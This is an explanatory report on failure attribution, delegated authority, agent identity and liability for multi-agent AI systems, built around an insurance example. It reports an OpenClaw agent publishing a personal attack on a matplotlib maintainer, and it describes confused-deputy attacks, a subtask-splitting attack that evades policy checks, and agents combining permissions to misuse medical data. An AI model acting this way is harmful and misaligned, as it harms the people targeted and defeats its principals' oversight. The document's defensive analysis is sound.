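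Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on short logs (9 steps on average) and long logs (29 steps on average) in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
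| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.2 | 12.7 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by only one log in identifying steps in long logs. The agent is easier to identify than the step, partly because there are fewer agents to choose from. Near misses are also common. *DeFA* (2026) reports that one model named the exact step in 27.2% of runs but came within three steps in 60.9%.

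Some of the difficulty may come from how models answer rather than what they can detect. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of smaller models as they processed the logs. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short logs, far more often than the model's own answers did. But the comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on examples labelled with the correct answers and the model was not.

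A harder problem is that the "correct" answers are themselves uncertain. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently examined 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of what the agents should have done. One may expect an agent to search the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks underrated language models by allowing only one correct answer. When models were scored on how well they ranked the steps that experts had marked, all of them did better than chance.

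People agree more closely on broader questions. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators sorted failures on a software benchmark into categories that separated, for example, an agent's mistakes from defects in the task. Their agreement was 0.929, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An AI system that could run the code and inspect the errors reached 0.833.

Agreement about which step caused a failure does not guarantee that it did. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this by restarting coding agents' failed runs from different points and estimating the chance of success from each. The chance should drop at a step that caused the failure, but it did not drop at 66% of the steps that AI judges had labelled as mistakes. Judges from different model families named the same step in only 21 of 57 cases,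 and the newest judges also found mistakes in most of the successful runs they examined. A step that looks wrong in a log can be harmless because the agent later recovers from it.

*Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, uses inserted errors rather than opinion to establish why a run failed. Each successful run was replayed up to a certain point, given an error, and kept only if it then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) reports that they come from 15 agent frameworks and cover 18 kinds of error. However, *DeFA* notes that some of the runs have more than one acceptable answer.

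The insurance case differs from these inserted errors because neither agent broke its own rules. Rerunning the system with the hospital's agent sending a different date would prevent the refusals, but so would changing how the insurer's agent reads the date. These tests therefore cannot show which organisation should have adapted to the other. That depends on what the two had agreed, or should have agreed. The investigators in these experiments also had the whole log, whereas the hospital, the insurer and the developer each hold only part of it.

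### When accountability cannot work at all

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, August 2026) argues that some conditions make accountability impossible however hard people try. The review identifies 20 of them, in nine categories, from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Several arise because many hands are involved, including agents that create further agents and responsibility that spreads across companies. Others have different causes, such as companies that profit from secrecy, officials who have responsibility on paper but no power to intervene, and laws that leave people's duties unclear.

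The conditions can reinforce one another. A long supply chain makes a system harder to understand and lets each supplier blame the next. One engineer in the interviews imagined an AI developer's excuse: "I am just using someone else's component."

The team applied its list to OpenClaw, the open-source agent program, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent's accounts looked like a human's, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it, so the maintainer had nobody to hold accountable.

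The claim that effort cannot help is stronger than this case supports. The operator could not be identified for a time, and a rule requiring agents to carry a traceable identity could have shortened that time. Nguyen and colleagues allow for such changes, because they use "regardless of effort" to mean as long as the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays the same. Their search for papers also used variants of the word "unaccountable", which made it more likely to find papers that already describe a failure. The list is therefore more useful for finding weak points in an arrangement than for showing how many arrangements cannot be fixed.

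## How authority is delegated to agents and taken back

The matplotlib maintainer couldn't hold anyone to account because nobody could tell whose agent had attacked him. If he had known, he would still have had to find out whether that person had allowed the agent to publish anything. A mandate is a record of who granted such a permission, to which agent, for which actions, on which resources and until when.

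*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the American common-law definition of agency, in which one person agrees to act on behalf of another and under their control. Both parties must be persons, so an AI agent does not strictly qualify. Only software, contracts and the law governing its principal give its authority any force.

### Following a mandate down a chain

Suppose that on the Monday after the 400 wrongful refusals, the insurer's claims manager tells the claims agent to reopen and settle those claims. The agent passes some of the work to a sub-agent that reads documents and some to the payment firm's agent.

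| Granted by | Granted to | Actions | Resources | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims manager | Claims agent | Read, approve, pay | The 400 claims, up to $5,000 each and $1 million in total | Friday, 18:00 |
| Claims agent | Document sub-agent | Read | Treatment records for the 400 claims | Thursday, 18:00 |
| Claims agent | Payment firm's agent | Pay | Approved claims among the 400, within the same limits | Friday, 17:00 |

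The sub-agent reads each record and reports when the doctor signed off the treatment. The claims agent approves the claim and sends it to the payment firm's agent with the chain of grants that leads back to the manager. Before it pays, the payment firm's agent checks that every grant in the chain is genuine and still valid, and that the claim falls within all of them.

The payment firm's agent has its own principal, the payment firm, which decides who may use its systems. A payment therefore needs the insurer's permission to spend the insurer's money and the payment firm's permission to use its network. The claims manager can grant only the insurer's permission.

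### Why each grant should be narrower

The claims agent may pass on only permissions that the manager gave it, where each permission covers one action on one resource at one time. If every agent in the chain follows this rule, none gains a permission that the manager did not give, however long the chain becomes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, goes further and recommends passing on only what the sub-task needs. An attacker who took over the document sub-agent could then read treatment records but could not pay anyone.

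Spending limits need an extra rule. If the claims agent engages three payment agents and gives each a limit of $1 million, no single limit exceeds the one the manager set, but together the three can spend $3 million. The claims agent has to divide its own limit among them, or somebody has to keep a running total of what they spend.

A mandate should also specify whether the agent may delegate. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can be good at a task but poor at judging which other agents to trust with it. For long chains of delegation, they propose points where an agent must stop and ask the person for new authority, unless a party accepts full liability for everything further down the chain.

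Many companies skip these steps and let an agent log in as an employee. If the claims manager can also delete files and change a hospital's bank details, so can the agent. The log then records only the manager's account, so it cannot show whether the employee or the agent was responsible, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*. An attacker may trick the agent into misusing its access, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US warned that such an attack can leave logs that "appear legitimate and delay detection", according to Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*.

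Permissions can also widen without an attacker. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a business platform that confined users to separate workspaces. When the software failed to tie a session to its workspace, it fell back on the user's general login, which had broader access. Engineers fixed this by making such requests fail.

An agent that holds permissions from several parties can combine them to do something none of them approved. Suppose the claims manager lets an agent read medical records and the marketing manager lets the same agent write to customers. The agent can then advertise a diabetes product to every diabetic patient. Checking each action separately would not catch this, because the agent is allowed both to read the records and to send the letters. The system has to track where the information in a letter came from and whether its source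 permits that use.

Tallam considers this problem unsolved in general, but cites evidence that tracking helps. One attack split a legitimate request into subtasks that were each harmless but together violated security policy, and it succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. In a separate experiment, a monitor that recorded which data each output depended on raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. The monitor was not tested against that attack, so we don't know how well it would have stopped it.

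Narrow mandates make an agent less useful, since part of its value is that its principal need not foresee every step. An agent with too little permission must keep asking for more, and people who get constant requests start approving them without reading them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse, and short-lived permissions with a person's approval for serious or irreversible actions.

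### Identity, authentication and authorisation

When a request for $2,500 arrives, the payment firm has to establish which agent sent it and whose agent that is (identity), whether the sender really is that agent (authentication), and whether the agent may do what it asks (authorisation). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST, treats these as separate problems.

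A digital signature can handle authentication. The insurer's agent uses a secret key to compute a code from its message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If somebody alters the message, the code no longer matches it. A thief who steals the secret key can also pass this check, and the real agent can pass it while requesting something it has no authority to request, such as $50,000.

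None of these checks would have prevented the original 400 refusals, because the agents were genuine and the insurer had authorised its agent to refuse claims. An agent can still make bad decisions within the limits of its mandate.

### Identifiers, registries, signed records and logs

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose shared systems outside the agents, much as roads need traffic lights as well as trained drivers. One such system would give an identifier to each agent instance, which is a model and its software running for a particular user. The model's name is not enough to identify an instance, because thousands of instances can share one model but have different principals and tools. An identifier can also link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Ordinary login tokens cannot do this, because each works only with a particular service.

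An identifier is of little use until someone can connect it to a responsible party. Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for verifying a person or company and then linking them to the agent or its actions. A registry can hold the link, as a vehicle registry does for licence plates. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls this lasting link ownership and distinguishes it from delegation, which gives an agent a temporary right to act. The insurer is still responsible for the claims agent after the agent's mandate ends on Friday.

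A signed delegation record is evidence of the mandate itself. In that paper's design, the human owner signs a credential that names the agent, its permissions and the period of validity. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens that each holder can restrict further but cannot widen. In one such design, called a macaroon, the holder adds a restriction and computes a new code from it and the old code. The next holder receives only the new code and cannot recover the old one to remove the restriction. Checking a macaroon requires the issuer's secret, which is awkward between companies. A related design, Biscuit, uses public keys, so the payment firm could check the chain without any of the insurer's secrets.

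Such checks need not slow agents down. Tallam reports that one implementation took 0.049 milliseconds per check and rejected all 600 attempted attacks. However, the implementation's designer chose the attacks, and a token can be valid even if the principal did not understand what authority it was granting.

Logs record what the agents then did. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code, or hash, computed from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. The log's operator could still recompute all the later hashes, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of a recent one. The method also doesn't reveal whether an entry was true when the agent wrote it, or whether the agent left something out. For such reasons, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) advises companies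 to keep records beyond an agent's reach and to treat the agent's own account as a claim.

According to Tallam, a useful record shows who started the work and what authority they had at the time, each delegation, each use of data and the permission that allowed it, and which results the agents combined. A reviewer should be able to judge the case from this record alone, because permissions in the live system may have changed since then.

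The record will usually have gaps between companies. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party monitor the one it hired and pass a signed report up the chain. The insurer would then rely on the payment firm's account of any subcontractor, which the payment firm has a reason to make flattering. The paper suggests that independent bodies certify how each party monitors others. But certifiers can fail too. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that often certified websites' privacy practices without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

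In the matplotlib case, a registry could have identified the agent's operator, and a delegation record could have shown whether the operator had permitted the agent to publish. The log would have shown what led to the attack. But the maintainer would still have needed someone with the power to hold the operator accountable.

### Standards in late 2026

The pieces exist, but no common standard combines them for agents. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reported that nobody had ratified a single agent identity standard by mid-year. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST in March that the identity systems agents depend on were still maturing. That month, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommended giving agents short-lived, unique identities and keeping audit trails tied to those identities.

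NIST has gone furthest in the US, though its work is still guidance. The February concept paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for each agent to have its own traceable identity, minimal and revocable access, and a record it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten. In November the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" and a draft project description as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) A practice guide with worked examples is due at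 the end of the project.

Widely used protocols covered only parts of the problem of delegating authority when Tomašev and colleagues reviewed them in February 2026. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, gave an agent full use of a tool and had no built-in way to limit the agent to read-only access. Agent2Agent, which carries tasks between agents, had no standard place for a chain of signatures. The payment protocol AP2 had signed mandates with spending limits but no way to recover money after a failed task.

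### Withdrawing a mandate

Suppose the claims manager discovers at 10:00 on Wednesday that some of the 400 claims are duplicates, and withdraws the mandate. The manager can do this because they granted it, and so can anyone with authority over the manager. The claims agent can cancel the grants it made to the other two agents. The payment firm can stop its own agent at any time, and the hospital can close access to its records, but neither can withdraw the mandate.

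American agency law lets a principal withdraw a human agent's authority at any time, even if the principal agreed by contract not to, though the principal may then owe damages. The withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Even then, an outsider who reasonably believes the agent still has authority can hold the principal to the agent's acts. By analogy, the insurer should notify the payment firm as well as its own agent.

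Withdrawing a grant should also end every grant below it. The simplest way is to let permissions expire quickly, but agents can do a lot in a short time:

actions after withdrawal ≤ actions per second × seconds until expiry

An agent that takes ten actions per second and holds a five-minute token can take up to 3,000 actions after the manager withdraws permission. A token that is valid for 50 actions limits this to 50, however fast the agent acts. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin (2026) in which such limits reduced unauthorised actions by a factor of 120. But an agent that acts once a day could keep using a 50-action token for seven weeks, so a token needs a time limit too. And if 20 sub-agents each hold such a token, together they can take 1,000 actions.

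Another method is to ask the issuer before every action. This closes the gap, but the work stops whenever the issuer's server fails, and the issuer can see everything the agents do. The issuer can instead send out a cancellation. Tallam describes a protocol that delivers one within a second, though not to agents that are offline. Companies may also lack the means to act on a withdrawal. Zuplo cites a survey by Kiteworks, a security vendor, in which 60% of organisations could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent.

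Tomašev and colleagues propose withdrawing some authority automatically. If an agent's reputation score dropped suddenly or a monitor detected suspicious behaviour, the system would cancel the agent's tokens along the whole chain. This would be faster than waiting for a manager, but a competitor could trigger it with false complaints. Anyone who can trigger it alone can halt other companies' work, which is a reason to consider requiring joint approval for the widest cancellations.

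### Work already under way

By 10:00 on Wednesday, the agents have paid 150 claims and approved another 50 that await payment. They have not opened the remaining 200. What happens next depends on when the system checks permission, for which Tallam distinguishes three policies.

If the agents' authority is checked only at the start, all 250 remaining claims go through. If it is checked at every access, the agents stop at their next step, and the hospital may be expecting 50 payments that do not arrive. If it is checked just before the final result is released, the agents can finish their analysis but cannot deliver it. This works better for a report than for a series of payments, because each payment takes effect before the final check. Tallam favours checking at every access for agents that work at machine speed, but thinks the organisation should make the choice itself, and make it openly.

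Stopping a task halfway can itself cause harm. If an agent has cancelled a patient's old insurance policy but not yet started the new one, the patient is uninsured. A mandate can therefore list steps that the agent must finish or reverse once begun. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents save their progress at regular checkpoints, so that a replacement can continue from the last one.

Reversing the 150 completed payments requires what Chan and colleagues call a rollback, a way to void or undo an agent's actions. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments. But merchants dislike sales that a customer's agent can undo, and users who can easily reverse mistakes have less reason to supervise their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest making users pay a premium or part of the loss.

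Information is harder to take back than money. The document sub-agent has already read treatment records, and its summaries may have reached other systems. The insurer can delete copies and flag decisions that relied on them, but only if its records show where the information went.

### An agent with two principals

Suppose the insurer and the hospital share one agent to settle disputed claims. The insurer tells the agent to hold every claim above $3,000 until a second doctor reviews it. The hospital tells the agent to pay every claim by Friday. On Friday afternoon, a claim for $4,000 still has no second review.

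If the agent may do anything that either principal permits, the hospital can spend the insurer's money. If it needs permission from both, the insurer can delay any payment by withholding permission. The second rule is safer for the insurer's money but does nothing to help the hospital meet its deadline.

A better mandate specifies in advance which company decides which subjects. The hospital might decide medical facts and the insurer might decide payments, with a named person at each company to resolve anything that isn't clearly one or the other. Under that division, the agent holds the $4,000 claim, tells the hospital why, and refers the missed deadline to the two named people. Each company can withdraw the permissions it granted, including access to its data, but not those the other granted.

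The insurer might also tell the agent to keep its review rule secret. The legal duty of loyalty generally forbids a human agent from acting for two parties with opposed interests in the same transaction unless both consent after proper disclosure. The same standard would require both companies to know the rule for conflicts before they share an AI agent. If they cannot agree on a rule, each should use its own agent, and the dispute becomes an ordinary negotiation between them.

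Leaving the model to work out whose instruction prevails would be risky. Tallam cites a test in which the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, missed 81% of the actions it should have caught. The test cases were designed to be ambiguous and difficult, and they did not involve two companies, but conflicting instructions are ambiguous in a similar way. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 OpenID Foundation white paper by South and colleagues, includes agents that act for several users among the cases that identity systems need to handle.

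### The cost to privacy and anonymity

Suppose a nurse uses a personal agent to tell a regulator that the hospital is billing for treatments it never gave. If every agent carries an identifier linked to its owner, and the hospital can find out who that owner is, the nurse may lose their job. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity can deter whistleblowers, expose people to harassment and discourage unusual ideas. A leaked record of which services an agent uses could also help attackers choose targets.

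An agent can be traceable to its owner without the owner's name being public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when necessary, for example in legal proceedings. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that don't reveal the information behind it. With such a proof, the nurse's agent could show that a registered nurse is responsible for the report without revealing which one.

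Such a proof protects the nurse, but it provides no name, so it would not help someone harmed by an anonymous agent. An agent could also use a different identifier with each service, so that nobody could combine its activities into a profile. But investigators would then find it harder to notice one agent causing harm in several places, and Chan and colleagues see detecting such patterns as one use of identifiers. The intermediary avoids both problems, but it has to hold a list of names that thieves, governments and employers may want.

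Chan and colleagues conclude that identity binding will not suit every use of agents. An agent that reads public web pages can reasonably stay anonymous, while one that moves $1 million of an insurer's money should not. The nurse's report falls between these cases. A false report could do serious damage, so a court should arguably be able to unseal the nurse's name, but the hospital should not be able to on its own.

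## Dividing duties and liability among the parties

If a court unseals the name of an agent's owner, it still has to decide what the owner should have done and how much the owner must pay, which the law treats as separate matters. Some duties apply before any harm occurs, such as testing software, disclosing its known faults and monitoring it in use, and a company can breach them even if nobody is ever harmed. Liability arises only after harm, and a company can be liable even if it ran every test.

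Duties set in advance help where a lawsuit would come too late or where the victim would never learn what happened. Liability can cover mistakes that no regulator thought to write a rule about, such as two companies interpreting the same date field differently.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A model provider develops a general-purpose model, a system provider builds an AI system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses the system under its own authority. Most duties of system providers and deployers apply only if the system is "high-risk". This category covers safety components of regulated products, and systems for sensitive uses in eight areas, including education and the administration of justice. The table applies the roles to the insurance example, assuming the system is high-risk.

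| Role | Who holds it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's developer | Give system providers information about the model. For the most capable models, also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents |
| System provider | The software vendor | Manage risks, make the system accurate, robust and secure, document and register it, and report serious incidents |
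| Deployer | The insurer | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the code requires developers to always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also test how a model behaves as an agent with tools. Neither the assessments nor the tests would reveal that a hospital and an insurer understand "authorised on" differently.

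The deployer's duties address the problem more directly. Under the amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers must ensure that the people who oversee a high-risk system have competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that gave its clerk 2.4 minutes per file would arguably breach this rule. If the insurer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Insurers and banks can meet the general monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial law already imposes.

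But the claims agent may not be high-risk. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but does not mention the payment of hospitals' claims. The vendor and the insurer might therefore owe none of these high-risk duties for the system that refused the 400 claims.

The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. As COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, the amendment did not postpone the general start of the transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system.

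| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the eight listed areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Private companies' high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that launches a premium-setting agent in November 2027 therefore has a reason to avoid major redesigns, including some that might make the agent safer.

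### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

Suppose the insurer starts using its claims agent to set premiums for individual customers. The agent becomes high-risk, the insurer becomes its provider, and the vendor stops being the provider of that system. The vendor must then give the insurer technical documentation, a description of the system's known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Under the Digital Omnibus, authorities can fine a vendor that refuses. These fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

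The vendor does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If a standard contract clause is enough, many vendors will presumably include one. The insurer would then have all of a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs. In the vendor's defence, the insurer would have known about the restriction when it bought the software and could have chosen another product for setting premiums.

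The European Commission has been stricter about disclaimers in a related context. Under its draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider cannot use a disclaimer to keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials present high-risk uses as feasible.

### Duties without the means to meet them

Kathrin Gardhouse, Amin Oueslati and Noam Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act gives downstream companies duties they may be unable to meet. The Act assumes that a vendor or deployer can manage risks using what its suppliers disclose. But those disclosures may arrive late or lack detail, and even good disclosures do not let an insurer monitor or override an agent.

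They consider the makers of agents' tools the hardest case, since a company that supplies only a tool is neither a model provider nor a system provider. Here the Act relies on written contracts, in which the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

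Supervision is also divided. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, but it generally oversees an AI system only if the same corporate group made both the system and its model. In the insurance example, the AI Office would oversee the developer's model while a national authority oversaw the vendor's agent. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt suggest that one central body pool the information companies already report. They doubt the AI Office has enough staff for its present work. It had 125 employees in late 2025, spread over six units with different tasks.

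The amendment comes closest to an official reply. It specifies what a former provider must hand over, adds the fines, and calls for Commission guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on responsibilities along the value chain among the documents the Commission planned for 2026. This answers part of the criticism, but the duty to hand over documents and access applies only when a new company becomes the provider. A deployer that uses a system for its original purpose still depends mainly on the instructions and its contract.

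The criticism is based only on the text of the law, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet and nobody can observe how suppliers respond to them. But it fits the general finding of Reed and colleagues that no company in the chain has both full knowledge and full control. They propose that regulators divide responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while the company that uses the AI remains primarily responsible.

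### The revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives injured people no right to sue. The main new EU law on compensation is the revised Product Liability Directive, which the European Parliament and Council (2024) adopted to replace rules from 1985. It covers software, including AI systems, and liability does not depend on fault. The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

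Suppose the hospital also uses an agent to calculate drug doses, and the agent's error causes a patient to receive an overdose. The patient can sue the vendor as the manufacturer. If a defect in the underlying model made the agent defective, the patient can also sue the model's developer as the manufacturer of a component. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions. If both companies are liable, either may have to pay the whole amount and then recover part of it from the other. Neither can exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

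The patient will rarely know how the agent works, so the Directive makes it easier to prove a claim. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the vendor fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The vendor can rebut these presumptions, but it cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was an update under its control.

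The hospital cannot use the Directive to recover its $1 million. Only natural persons can claim under it (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026), and it compensates for injury and for damage to property or data, not for unpaid bills. The hospital would have to rely on its contracts or on national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill gaps in national rules, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

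EU states must apply the revised Directive from 9 December 2026, and many will probably be late. At the start of November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, with 12 states partly done and 13 without significant progress. It did not list Germany as finished, although Germany had published its law on 27 October. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a patient in a late state may be unable to use the new rules against a vendor. In every state, products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, though a substantial modification can bring them under the new ones.

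National versions also differ, even though the Directive leaves states little freedom. Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test for technical difficulty, which makes the presumptions easier to obtain. Germany's change matters more for systems with many suppliers, because its courts can order companies outside the lawsuit, including suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). A patient who sues the vendor could then seek records from the model's developer. But the developer can withhold trade secrets, and the court does not presume a defect if the developer discloses nothing.

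### Singapore's framework and American law

Singapore has chosen guidance rather than legislation. In January 2026 it launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Anita Srinivasan, on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, calls the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tasks and access before using it, keep people meaningfully accountable, test and monitor the agent, and inform and train its users. It also recommends that companies agree in advance who is responsible for what. An insurer and a vendor that followed this advice might have assigned somebody to test the date field. But the framework does not bind them, and it gives the hospital no right to compensation.

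In the United States, liability for harm that several companies' agents cause together depends mainly on state law and on doctrines that predate AI agents. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If three companies' agents cause a loss together, none of the companies can use that defence, but the statute has no rule for dividing the loss among them.

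Srinivasan explains why the older doctrines fit badly. Product liability distinguishes the company that assembles a product from those that supply its components. An agent can choose other companies' agents while it works, so it is unclear whether the first agent's developer "assembled" anything. An employer's liability for its workers requires a principal who authorised the work, and a chain of agents may cross several companies without anyone choosing the links. Courts can also hold several wrongdoers liable for the same harm, but the claimant needs evidence about each one, which Srinivasan considers nearly impossible to get without records of what the agents sent each other.

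American courts have sometimes relaxed that burden. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his. The injured man knew who had fired and that both had been careless, but a hospital that cannot identify the companies behind three agents lacks both pieces of information. The hospital in the insurance example faces a further obstacle because American courts often reject negligence claims between businesses for purely financial losses. It would probably do better to sue the insurer under their contract.

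Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require a record of every handoff between agents, much like the delegation records described earlier, and to adopt explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless the developer proves otherwise.

### Four ways to divide a loss

Suppose nobody notices the error in the claims system until after the deadline for correcting the claims, and the hospital loses the full $1 million. A court finds the hospital blameless. It assigns 50% of the responsibility to the insurer, which never tested the agent on real files, and 30% to the vendor, which wrote the faulty rule. The remaining 20% goes to a consultancy that connected the insurer's and the hospital's systems. The vendor is insolvent and can pay nothing.

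The table shows how much of the loss each party finally bears under four rules, leaving aside legal costs.

| Rule | Hospital | Insurer | Consultancy | Vendor's liability insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party pays its share | $300,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | – |
| Any party can be made to pay the whole | $0 | $800,000 | $200,000 | – |
| One designated party pays (here, the insurer) | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 | – |
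| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | $0 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

If each party pays only its share, the hospital bears the vendor's unpaid $300,000. This protects the insurer and the consultancy from paying for another party's mistake, but it leaves the loss with the one party that did nothing wrong. The hospital must also identify and sue every company, and each has a reason to argue that the others owe more.

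Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the full $1 million from any liable company that has the money, without needing to know the correct shares. In the table, the hospital sues the insurer, which then recovers $200,000 from the consultancy and nothing from the vendor. Some legal systems would divide the vendor's share between the two solvent companies. In a ratio of 50 to 20, the insurer would bear $714,286 in total and the consultancy $285,714.

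If the missing share stays with whoever paid first, the hospital's choice of defendant determines who bears it. If the hospital sues the consultancy, the consultancy pays $1 million, recovers $500,000 from the insurer, and bears the other $500,000 despite being only 20% responsible. This rule can discourage small, solvent companies from joining a shared system and lead claimants to sue the richest participant they can show was liable.

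Many places mix the two rules. In California, defendants at fault are jointly liable for a victim's economic losses, but each pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering.

The third rule comes from nuclear law. Under the main international conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident even if it was not at fault, and victims cannot sue its suppliers. The operator can recover money from a supplier only in narrow cases, for example if a written contract provides for it. The conventions allow limits on the operator's liability and require the operator to hold insurance or another financial guarantee. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) shows that product liability law excludes these accidents and leaves them to the conventions.

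Under this rule, how much the hospital receives depends heavily on whom the law designates. If the law names the insurer, the hospital receives everything. If it names the insolvent vendor and does not require insurance, the hospital receives nothing and cannot sue the two companies that could pay. A fund could cover such cases. The EU's Product Liability Directive allows states to set one up for injured people when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without public money.

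The fourth rule removes the need to prove fault and requires each company to insure itself. The vendor's liability insurer pays the missing $300,000, so everyone who buys such policies ultimately bears the cost. The insurer and the consultancy would also have policies for their own shares. The hospital is fully protected only if the vendor's policy is valid and large enough. If the policy has a limit of $100,000, a shortfall of $200,000 remains. The hospital bears it if each party pays only its share, and the other companies bear it if liability is joint.

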